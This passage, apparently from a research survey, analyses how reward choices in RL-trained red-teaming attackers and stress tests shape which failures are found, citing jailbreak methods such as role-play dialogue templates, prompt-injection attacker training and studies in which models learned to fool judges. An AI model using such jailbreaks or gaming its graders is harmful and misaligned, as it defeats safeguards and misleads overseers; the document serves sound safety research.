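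Corso and colleagues ran the search on a scene with two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the crossing. They counted a failure whenever the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. They asked for 25 failures, and in all 25 the lead car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. The car could not have avoided this, so the failures were of very little use to an engineer trying to improve the driving policy.

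They then changed the reward for failures only. Instead of 0, a failure with trajectory $\tau$ earned

$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}D(\tau,\tau_i),$$

where the $\tau_i$ are the best failures found so far, $\mu$ is their number and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. To compute $D$, the program cuts each path into the same number of segments and averages the distance between the centres of matching segments. A crash on the same path as all the earlier ones still earns 0, and a crash 3 metres away from each of them earns $3\gamma$. With the same number of search iterations, the results were:

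| Kind of failure | Original reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and car | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures were of kinds the original search had not returned. In some, the lead car braked too little, and in others, the second car followed too closely. Both behaviors may be faults in the driving policy.

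Two parts of the original reward could have caused the narrow result. The distance term rewards bringing a pedestrian close to a car, but no term rewards bringing the two cars close together. If the cars almost touch while the nearest pedestrian is 5 metres away, the penalty is 15,000, the same as if the cars had stayed far apart. The likelihood term may also favour pedestrians who walk up to a stopped car, if that behaviour is less unusual than the sensor noise needed to confuse a moving car. The dissimilarity reward keeps both terms, so comparing the two searches can't separate their effects. The comparison also can't show whether a denser or sparser reward would have found more, because runs that found no failure received the same graded penalty in both searches.

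The algorithm returns only the 25 failures with the highest total reward, so the original search may have found crashes between cars but ranked them too low to report. The reward would then have selected failures twice, first by guiding the search and then by determining which ones were reported.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, removed the distance term from the reward. Their deep reinforcement learning agent then found no failures in 100 iterations. They note that the likelihood term can lead the search away from failures, since a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely events. But they also moved the pedestrian's starting point farther from the car's lane in these tests, and reported how likely the failures were but not their kinds. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*,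 describe an aircraft collision-avoidance test that used a likelihood term without a distance term and found a variety of failures. Because that is a different system, the result shows only that a likelihood term doesn't always lead to a single kind of failure.

Another of Corso and colleagues' experiments tests the view more directly, because it changes which crashes count. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of formal driving rules for judging whether a driver responded properly to a dangerous situation. In this variant a collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. That fraction also replaces the distance term, with the aim of giving credit for improper driving. (The published formula subtracts the fraction, which would penalise improper driving, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

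In a test with one pedestrian and a different learning algorithm, they sampled 1,000 runs from each trained policy and kept every collision. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. Under the new reward, the car drove improperly at some point in every run that ended in a collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. Changing the reward shifted the search from pedestrians' behavior to the car's own mistakes.

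### Toxicity as the reward

Red teaming of language models began with a score that has a similar blind spot. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. The attacker wrote opening questions. A smaller classifier, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, estimated the probability $r$ that the chatbot's reply was offensive.

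The attacker first wrote half a million questions without any training, and 3.7% of the replies were offensive. Perez and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward $-\log(1-r)$. Any text without a question mark received a reward of −3.

The logarithm gives extra weight to blatantly offensive replies. A reply with $r=0.9$ gets a reward of 2.3 and one with $r=0.99$ gets 4.6, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as going from 0 to 0.9. A reply that leaks private data in a friendly tone and scores $r=0.02$ gets a reward of about 0.02.

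They tried three weights for the KL penalty (0.4, 0.35 and 0.3) and put the rest of the weight on the reward. The success rate below is the percentage of replies that the classifier labeled offensive at a threshold of 0.5.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker before training | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 61.6% |
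| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 69.1% |

At the lowest KL weight, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of these asked a version of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The attacker had found a reliable way to get offensive replies and repeated it.

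That repetition could occur with any score. The replies to the original half a million questions provide better evidence that the score selects the failures. Perez and colleagues searched them again, this time for at least 13 consecutive words from the chatbot's training data, and found 1,709 replies that leaked such text. In 821 of these, the leaked words appeared only once in the training data. A different detector thus revealed a different kind of failure in the same set of questions and replies.

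In another test, the untrained attacker wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 replies contained one. Some replies gave a real hospital's number as the chatbot's own. A polite reply like this contains nothing for an offensiveness classifier to detect, although it directs strangers to call the hospital. The experiment shows that the chatbot had many failures that the offensiveness reward gave an attacker no incentive to find. It doesn't measure how many leaks that reward caused the trained attacker to miss, because Perez and colleagues didn't train an attacker on either of these detectors.

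Calm, accurate and dangerous advice is likely to score low because of how toxicity is defined. *aiXamine* (2025) defines it as disrespectful, hostile or irrational remarks that may discourage others from joining a conversation. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) lists six categories for Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity detector: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. None of them covers correct instructions for a crime. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) reports that Perspective also tends to give longer texts lower scores, which would further reduce the reward for a long, detailed answer.

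Some benchmarks nevertheless use toxicity to measure this kind of compliance. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) gives a model clearly harmful instructions, runs a toxicity classifier on the answers and reports one minus their average toxicity. By that measure, a model that politely explains how to steal someone's identity could look nearly as safe as one that refuses.

Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence in *When LLM Meets DRL*. They ran a toxicity classifier on questions from AdvBench, all of which ask for something harmful, and found that a few scored far higher than the rest. They inferred that the questions differ in how much harm they could do, and used the 50 highest-scoring test questions as their "most harmful" set. But the high scores may reflect ugly wording instead. The classifier also scored the requests, not the answers, so the results only suggest how it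 would score dangerous advice written in a calm tone.

Researchers still use toxicity as a reward and an evaluation metric. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, scores them on the toxicity they elicit and the diversity of their prompts. *Active Attacks* (2025) also starts from a toxicity reward, though its classifier takes both the attack and the response as input. A toxicity classifier's training labels matter more than its name. If the labellers counted dangerous advice as toxic, the classifier can reward an attacker for eliciting it.

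Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed classifier can miss whole kinds of failure, and suggest lowering the threshold at which a reply counts as harmful. A lower threshold helps people sort replies after the attack, but it would not change what the attacker learns, because the reward uses the classifier's probability directly, without a threshold.

### The same attacker with two classifiers

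The most direct test of this view on language models would change only the classifier and keep the attacker, target and algorithm fixed. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* when they tried to make GPT-3 produce false statements.

They trained one set of classifiers on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 true and false claims. For the other, they had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The third label covered opinions, vague remarks and obscure facts. They then trained attackers the same way against each set. The reward combined the classifiers' confidence that a statement was false with a bonus for varied prompts.

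| Training data for the classifiers | Statements classed as false before the attack | During the attack | What the attacker elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's statements, three labels | 30% | 74% | Text about American politics, on themes common in misinformation |
| CREAK, two labels | 61% | 95% | Toxic text and descriptions of violence that made no true or false claim |

The attacker trained on CREAK's classifiers had the higher success rate, but Casper and colleagues saw no tendency towards falsehood in the text it elicited. With only the labels "true" and "false" available, these classifiers labelled violent fragments "false", and the attacker then produced more of them. The other classifiers had a third label that they could apply to text that makes no claim.

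This would have been hard to predict from the usual accuracy figures. On held-out examples from their own datasets, the CREAK classifiers recognised 75% of false statements and the others only 44%. The two tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a classifier that does well on ordinary examples can still be a poor reward because an attacker searches for unusual ones. Replacing the human labels with labels from ChatGPT also produced classifiers from which the attacker could earn a high reward without eliciting falsehoods.

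The evidence has gaps. The percentages come from the same classifiers that provided the rewards, and Casper and colleagues judged the final texts by reading them but did not have people label them as true or false. Many of the political examples are barely coherent, so calling them "misinformation" is an overstatement.

They also ran each attack only twice, and repeated runs differed. In a separate experiment with a toxicity reward, one run produced examples mostly about men and women, while the other produced examples mostly about gay people and the police. In the falsehood experiment, both runs with the three-label classifiers ended up on politics, but one produced examples about the parties accusing each other and the other about Obama and Republican candidates. The general area seems to have depended on the classifier, and the specific topic within it on chance.

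### Similarity to one answer

A toxicity score has another weakness, which is that a response can be harmful without answering the attacker's question. Chen and colleagues designed their reward to fix this. Their system, RLbreaker, wraps a harmful question in a template, and a small trained network chooses which of five rewriting operations a helper model should apply to the template next. If $u$ is the target's response, $\hat u$ is a reference answer from a model without safety training, and $\Phi$ is the encoder, the reward is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings,

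$$r=\frac{\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(\hat u)}{\|\Phi(u)\|\,\|\Phi(\hat u)\|}.$$

A response that means much the same as the reference earns a reward close to 1. In training, an attack on a question ends after five steps or once the reward passes 0.7.

Their results support the case against harmful-content detectors. GPTFUZZER, an evolutionary search they used for comparison, stops when its own detector reports harmful content. Against Llama2-70b-chat, that detector flagged the responses to 79% of the test questions, but GPT-4 judged that only 15% of the questions had been answered. For RLbreaker, which did not use the detector, the detector also flagged 79%, and GPT-4 judged that 52.5% had been answered. The detector overstated the success of both methods, but by much more for GPTFUZZER.

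Rewarding similarity keeps the attacker on topic, but it also favours answers that resemble the single reference. Suppose a question has two equally dangerous answers that describe different methods, and the reference describes the first. With invented numbers, the first answer might score 0.90, the second 0.65, and a refusal that discusses the topic at length 0.60. The two real failures differ by 0.25, while the second failure and the refusal differ by 0.05. Under the formula from the previous section, with a KL weight of 0.05, the 0.25 gap multiplies the odds of the first method relative to the second by $e^5$, or about 148.

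Chen and colleagues accept that their reward can miss responses that answer the question differently from the reference. They consider it unnecessary to collect every valid answer because they use the references only in training and have GPT-4 judge success in testing. The reported success rate therefore avoids this bias, but the attacker still learns which attacks to try from the biased reward.

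They also report the average similarity for several attacks, so readers can compare the reward with GPT-4's verdicts. PAIR, in the table below, has a language model revise its attack after reading the target's response.

| Target | Attack | Average similarity | Questions answered, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70b-chat | RLbreaker | 0.80 | 52.5% |
| Llama2-70b-chat | PAIR | 0.70 | 0.9% |
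| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | RLbreaker | 0.75 | 100% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | GPTFUZZER | 0.79 | 56.9% |

PAIR almost never succeeded against Llama2-70b-chat, yet its average similarity was about the value at which RLbreaker stops attacking a question in training. Against Mixtral, GPTFUZZER had the higher similarity and the much lower success rate. (RLbreaker has an advantage in the last column, because in testing it can try several templates and stops when GPT-4 reports a success.)

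*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* reports a baseline test that sent harmful questions to four models without any attack. The models refused most of them, but the average similarity to the reference answers ranged from 0.41 to 0.64. Much of the score apparently rewards mentioning the right subject, which leaves a fairly narrow range for distinguishing a refusal from a real answer.

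The reference answer can also be bad. According to the same study, even a model without safety training sometimes refuses, so some reference answers may be refusals. When that happens, a refusal by the target closely matches the reference and earns a high reward, while a successful attack earns less. The study's success measure also requires that the response contain no refusal words, which should catch many of these cases in testing, but the reward has no such check. If the reference model tends to refuse the most extreme requests, the attacker is rewarded for drawing out refusals on the harms that a tester would most want to know about.

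A vague or mistaken reference causes a milder version of this problem. Chen and colleagues took their references from a 7-billion-parameter model and attacked targets as large as Llama2-70b-chat. A larger model's answer may be more precise and more dangerous, and therefore less similar to the reference. A tester could discard refusals, collect references from several models and reward the highest similarity to any of them. This would help the agent find known kinds of answer, but a failure unlike all the references would still score low.

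Chen and colleagues found that RLbreaker still succeeded more often with the similarity reward than with a cruder one, which gave 1 to any response without refusal words and 0 otherwise. Against Vicuna-7b, GPT-4 judged that RLbreaker got an answer to every test question, but only 32.5% of the responses were free of refusal words. RLbreaker's templates often led the target to write a dialogue in which one character refuses and another complies. The cruder reward would have scored most of these successes 0 and so discouraged a strategy that worked very well, which may partly explain the lower success rate.

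### Whether the target is simply weak there

A narrow set of failures may come from one glaring weakness in the target rather than from the score, and a good attacker should find such a weakness repeatedly. The car in Koren and colleagues' original crossing study ignored every pedestrian who was not yet on the road, and the search exploited this. The chatbot's trouble with invisibility was also real, since 46% of its replies containing the word "invisibility" were offensive before any reinforcement learning.

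Repetition may even be what the tester asked for. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren and colleagues explain that the most likely failure is useful because its probability is an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. A tester who wants only that limit doesn't need varied failures. But Koren and colleagues also want the method to uncover failure modes so that engineers can fix them, and 25 versions of one unavoidable collision do little to help with that.

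Keeping the target fixed and changing the score tests whether the target is responsible for which failures are found. Corso and colleagues did this and found crashes that the search with the original reward had missed. Perez and colleagues applied a different score to replies they already had and found 1,709 leaks. In both cases the first set of failures was real but did not include all of the target's weaknesses. Casper and colleagues' result with CREAK is harder to attribute to the target, because the attacker mostly found a weakness in the classifier.

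The changes to the driving rules and the falsehood classifier are better evidence for this view than the dissimilarity reward, because both changed which failures earned a reward. The dissimilarity reward changed only how much a repeated crash earned, so it supports rewarding attackers for novelty at least as strongly as it supports this view.

Even so, the choice of score can't account for all of the narrowness. Perez and colleagues' three trained attackers had the same target and classifier, and differed only in the weight of the KL penalty. As that weight fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the share of unique three-word sequences in their questions fell from 60.5% to 23.3%.

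## Judge scores and probabilities as the reward

A tester wants to know whether the target's reply is the failure in question, and toxicity and similarity scores are only proxies for that. A judge model can rate it more directly, but the attacker's reward then depends on the judge's ratings, including the mistaken ones.

### Turning a verdict into a number

The simplest reward is a yes-or-no label. *PISmith* (2026), a method for training prompt-injection attackers, uses GPT-4o-mini to label whether the target's response follows the injected task.

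A rubric score combines several answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built one to evaluate attacks, though it could equally serve as a reward. A language model decides whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

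With invented ratings, this formula can be compared with a plain average of the three items:

| Reply | Not refused | Specific | Convincing | StrongREJECT score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal that discusses the topic at length | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Willing but empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Detailed nonsense | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Useful answer | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

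Under the plain average, an attacker can earn half a point without getting past a refusal. Multiplying by the refusal item prevents this, and Bullwinkel and colleagues also multiply the criteria in their training rubric. But all refusals then score 0, so the attacker again learns nothing from a group of them. A zero on any one factor also makes the whole reward zero, so if the judge mistakes some kind of compliant reply for a refusal, the attacker earns nothing for eliciting it, however harmful it is. StrongREJECT still averages its other two items, so detailed nonsense gets half marks.

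The third form is a probability. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked a judge whether a solution was correct, took the difference between its raw scores for "Yes" and "No", converted this difference into a calibrated probability, and used that as the reward.

### Why most rewards can be false

Suppose 1% of attempts truly succeed, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly passes 2% of failures. Of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed, and 90 of those earn a reward. The other 9,900 fail, but 198 of those also earn a reward. So 198 of the 288 rewarded attempts, or 69%, are false successes, even though the judge is right about 97.9% of all attempts.

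The proportion depends heavily on how often the attacker really succeeds:

| True success rate | Real successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 4% | 360 | 192 | 35% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 17% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 2% |

Tava's attacker started at a judged success rate of about 4%. An attacker facing a well-defended target starts nearer the top row, so its early training takes place there.

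Whether training then reduces the false share depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. If they are random, any failed attack earns 0.02 on average and a real success earns 0.90, so training favours real successes and the false share shrinks as in the table. But suppose that 198 of the 9,900 failures have a trait that always fools the judge, and the other failures never fool it. The error rate is still 2%, but attacks with this trait earn 1.0, more than real successes, and the attacker already writes them twice as often as it succeeds. Training will therefore make the trait more common. The usual accuracy figures are the same for both judges.

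*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests which of a judge's systematic errors a model learns to exploit. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using as the only reward the verdict of a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges accept some worthless answers, including a lone opening brace and the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues predicted that the model would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the rate at which the model already writes the pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it.

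In 12 of 36 runs, the model learned to exploit a pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A serious flaw in a judge can therefore do little harm if the model rarely encounters it. When the researchers blocked the first pattern by rule in two runs, the model exploited a different one only 10 and 20 training steps later.

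All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early answers there, compared with nearly two thirds on easy problems, so each accepted answer stood out more from its group and received a larger advantage. An attacker facing a robust target also succeeds rarely, so each success receives a larger advantage. But natural exploitation may be rarer than these runs suggest, because the model wrote the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers before Lyu and colleagues mixed them into its training data. Three control runs without this step showed no exploitation.

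### Credit below the success threshold

A continuous score also rewards replies that don't count as successes. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a financial-services system. When the goal was to make the system violate a policy, a judge gave the target's reply a compliance score $c$ between 0 and 1, and the attacker's reward was $1-c$. An attack counted as a break if $c$ was below 0.25, which means a reward above 0.75. As with Perez and colleagues' classifier, the reward did not depend on this threshold.

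Take a group of 12 attacks, as in their runs, in which 11 earn 0.1 and one earns 0.6. None of them is a break. Standard GRPO gives the best attack an advantage of +3.32, exactly what it would have received for a reward of 1.0. Liu and colleagues add 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, which restores some of the scale:

| Reward of the best attack | Standard GRPO | With 0.1 added |
|---|---|---|
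| 0.2 | +3.32 | +0.72 |
| 0.6 | +3.32 | +1.92 |
| 1.0 | +3.32 | +2.37 |

This weakens the push towards faint near-misses, whether or not they reflect real progress.

Wang's experiments show how far a model can climb a judge's probability without improving. Two small Qwen models solved school mathematics problems, and the judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. These are the results on held-out problems for the smaller model, before and after 150 training steps:

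| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded correctness instead, this model ended at 32%, so the training recipe alone doesn't explain the fall to 9%. The larger model gained about five percentage points from the same change of reward. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions. In one accepted by the 7B judge, every step was right except the last sum. The equivalent in red teaming would be a reply that reads like full compliance but contains an error that makes it useless.

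Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. A judge's size alone did not prevent it from being fooled. With judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose 37%, 67% and 85% of the way from its starting value to 100%.

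### A safety judge under training pressure

These mathematics experiments suggest that a graded score is easy to exploit, but a safety experiment found the opposite. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. They trained target models to be safe, so a model earned more reward when Jev gave its replies a lower probability of harm. A model could therefore exploit Jev by writing harmful replies that Jev rated as unlikely to be harmful.

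They compared two rewards from the same judge. One was the probability that the reply was harmless, and the other was 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A second classifier, Qwen3Guard, independently identified harmful replies. The figures below are the percentage of replies to harmful requests that Qwen3Guard called harmful but Jev passed with at least 93% confidence. They come from two Llama-3.1-8B runs for each reward.

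| Reward | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 1.48% | 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 1.74% | 1.30% |
| 0 or 1, run 1 | 2.41% | 3.93% |
| 0 or 1, run 2 | 2.00% | 3.74% |

Passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used the probability as the reward, significantly in seven of them, and rose significantly in both runs with the 0-or-1 reward. One likely reason is that a reply just on the safe side of the threshold already received the full 0-or-1 reward, so making it safer would not have increased the reward. The 0-or-1 reward also gave no training signal for 92% of the groups for harmful requests, compared with 70% to 75% for the probability. An attacker trained with a 0-or-1 reward at a threshold of 0.5 would likewise receive the full reward for replies that the judge finds barely more harmful than not.

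The absolute levels are less certain than the direction. Two people labelled 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and only 13.3% were harmful according to the final labels. The labellers also often disagreed with each other.

Lee and colleagues also tested Jev on 1,609 human-labelled replies before any training. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful replies and never confidently flagged a harmless one. An attacker trained with such a judge would be rewarded for few false successes at first, but would get almost no reward for about one in nine real failures. A second judge might not catch those failures, since two open safety classifiers, WildGuard and Llama-Guard-3, confidently missed 16 and 15 of the same 30 replies. If its errors were independent of Jev's, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three.

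### Attacks that score well and yield nothing

Inflated scores were a problem in red teaming before anyone trained attackers on modern judges. In 2024, Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, but most of the replies they got were vacuous or incoherent. They had five people rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of attack and compared the median rating with automated scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a check for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48, OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.16, and the StrongREJECT rubric was off by 0.01.

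They traced much of the inflation to a side effect of the attacks. Strategies that made safety-trained models more willing to answer also tended to worsen the answers of a model without safety training, and lowered GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. A judge that checks only for willingness therefore rewards an attacker for strategies that make the answers it wants worse.

Even a judge that looked almost unbiased in 2024 can fail when an attack searches hard enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) ran five attacks on four open models and flagged successes with a fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the apparent successes were false. The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round. It also reports that the number of replies falls from the least harmful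 of five levels to the most harmful, so the top three levels could not have held 78% of them. The labellers were lenient, counting a reply as harmful even if the instructions it gave would not have worked.

One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even a judge with a small error rate had many chances to record a false success. This attack had the highest attack success rate in one comparison that counted a request as broken if the judge flagged any reply to it. It had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were truly harmful.

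They also tested four other judges on a balanced set of these replies, and accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier, which provided the reward for Tava's attacker, scored 45% on replies from Llama-3.1-8B to unmodified requests and 58% on those from Gemma-27B. These figures are weak evidence about accuracy on easy cases because the set contains only replies that had already satisfied one judge, but an attacker earns its reward from replies of this kind.

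### Verified outcomes

The obvious way to avoid a judge's mistakes is to reward something that a program can check. *David vs. Goliath* does this with its main reward, which the attacker earns for a confirmed forbidden action or a leaked secret. A judge's mistake can't produce this reward, but the researchers also added a judge-based bonus, and the attacker's success rate fell when they removed it. Liu and colleagues score attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions by looking for runs of eight matching words.

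*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a red-teaming agent that OpenAI trained at the scale of its largest reinforcement learning runs. For direct prompt injections, a program checks whether the target broke a rule such as keeping a number secret, and attacks that violate the test's own restrictions earn 0. No such check exists for requests that the target should refuse, so a rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. To protect this rubric, one filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to rework it, and another rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

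When a program verifies only part of an agent's work, the agent can still exploit the judge that scores the rest. *Gaia2* (2026) reports experiments in which a program checked an agent's actions and a language model judged the details that the program could not. The agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept them. Adding a style check stopped this.

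Replacing a judge with a program that verifies success reduces false successes, but it also narrows the set of failures the attacker is rewarded for finding. If only executed actions or leaked strings count, the attacker earns no reward for eliciting bad medical advice or persuasive misinformation.

### False failures and neglected failures

Judge error can lead an attacker to produce false failures, and a judge's preferences can narrow the range of real failures the attacker finds. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger. Wang and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and Schwinn and colleagues all found it outside attacker training, and there are also direct cases. Liu and colleagues examined 274 breaks that their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had credited even though its written explanations hinted at a mismatch with the goal. One author reviewed them and found that the attack had missed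 its goal in every case. Those cases were hand-picked, so they don't give an error rate, and Liu and colleagues caution that a judge's error doesn't prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a clearer case of exploitation. The attacker had some control over the term the target had to produce, and it learned that simply repeating the term would make the target echo it.

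Training on judge scores doesn't always lead to reward hacking. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports no significant reward hacking with a varied set of judge rewards, and its attackers still beat the untrained model when different detectors measured success. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) checked its results with a separate judge and with people, who largely agreed with the automated scores.

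The case for the second effect rests mostly on theory and indirect evidence. Suppose that a judge recognises 95% of real failures in one class and 60% in another, and misses the rest at random within each class. Even a yes-or-no label then gives an average reward of 0.95 for the first class and 0.60 for the second. By the earlier KL formula, with $\beta = 0.1$, this gap multiplies the odds of the first class by $e^{3.5}$, or about 33. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy does vary with the category of harm, and suggest that current evaluations may favour harms that are easy to judge. In Lee and colleagues' runs with the 0-or-1 reward, the harm that Jev missed rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points on medical and mental-health requests but by only about one point elsewhere, although a second reference judge did not confirm the difference.

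None of these studies trained the same attacker against different judges and then had people sort the real failures by class. Casper and colleagues came closest by comparing two classifiers, but with the worse classifier their attacker produced few real failures to sort.

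## The view that dense feedback reaches failures a sparse reward misses

A 0-or-1 reward also biases which failures an attacker finds, even when a program verifies every success, because the attacker can learn only from failures it already triggers by chance. On this view, graded feedback reduces the bias by leading the attacker to failures it would otherwise almost never reach.

The strength of the bias depends on how rare each failure is at the start of training. Wen and colleagues trained their attacker on 310 goals, with eight attempts per goal in each of 40 passes, or about 99,000 attempts. Suppose the untrained attacker hits one failure class once in 20 attempts, another once in 1,000 and a third once in a million. If these rates stayed fixed, the run would produce about 5,000 successes from the first class and 100 from the second, and would have about a 90% chance of producing none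 from the third. In practice, rare classes usually do worse, because the common class's lead grows during training.

### An easy target beside a hard one

Wen and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained an attacker to write prompt injections with plain GRPO. The attacker succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special defence against such attacks. Even after long training, its success rate stayed near zero against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of the same model with extra training to resist prompt injection.

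Training on an easy target first and then switching did not help. The attacker overfitted to the easy target, and its attacks on GPT-4o still earned almost nothing when training continued there. But midway through training on Llama, a few of its attacks also worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. Their recipe, RL-Hammer, therefore trains against both targets from the start. They list the reward case by case, but it amounts to a weighted sum,

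$$r = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)e,$$

where $h$ is 1 if the attack breaks the hard target and 0 otherwise, $e$ is the same for the easy target, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. An attack that breaks only the easy target now earns $1-\alpha$, so a group in which every attack fails on the hard target can still teach the attacker something.

With this reward, the attacker improved first on the easy target and then on the hard one. With a "hard" reward that gave no partial credit, it learned much more slowly and ended with weaker attacks. On 100 new goals, the attackers trained with partial credit made Meta-SecAlign-8B carry out the injected action for 98% of the goals. In a separate run, the rate for GPT-4o was also 98%.

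Another experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how partial credit can go wrong. The attacker had to put each attack between two markers, because without this rule it sometimes drifted into endless repetition. The researchers rewarded an attack only if it succeeded and had the right format. When they tried a separate bonus for the format, the attacker quickly learned to produce the format and neglected the attack. Its success rate stayed low even when the bonus had a small weight.

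GRPO's scaling is a likely explanation. Suppose all eight attacks in a group fail and four of them have the right format. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the bonus is 1 or 0.01. A small weight therefore doesn't weaken the push toward the right format in groups where every attack fails, which is where the attacker most needs guidance. Once all eight attacks have the right format, the group again gives no training signal, and the attacker is no closer to a success. Breaking an easier target earns credit through the same mechanism, but it helps because some of the attacks that do so also break the hard target.

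### A direct comparison of dense and sparse rewards

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* compares a dense reward with a sparse one, holding everything else fixed. The researchers trained an attacker like RLbreaker on 20 harmful questions, five times for each reward. They counted an attack as successful if the response had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference answer and contained no refusal words. The table gives the success rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

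| Target | No attack | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% (1.8–25.6) | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% (16.3–33.7) | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% (3.1–29.4) | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% (28.2–49.3) | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The dense reward led by about four percentage points on both Llama models, but the intervals overlap. The sparse reward led by 17 points on Qwen and 10 on Tiny-aya, with no overlap in the intervals. The clearest differences therefore favour the sparse reward, although the paper's abstract lists dense rewards among the main drivers of success.

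The researchers suggest that a sparse reward works poorly against targets that refuse often, while a dense one can mislead the attacker when the target is weaker. The results only partly fit this explanation, because Qwen complied with unmodified questions about as rarely as the smaller Llama model did, yet the sparse reward had its largest lead against Qwen.

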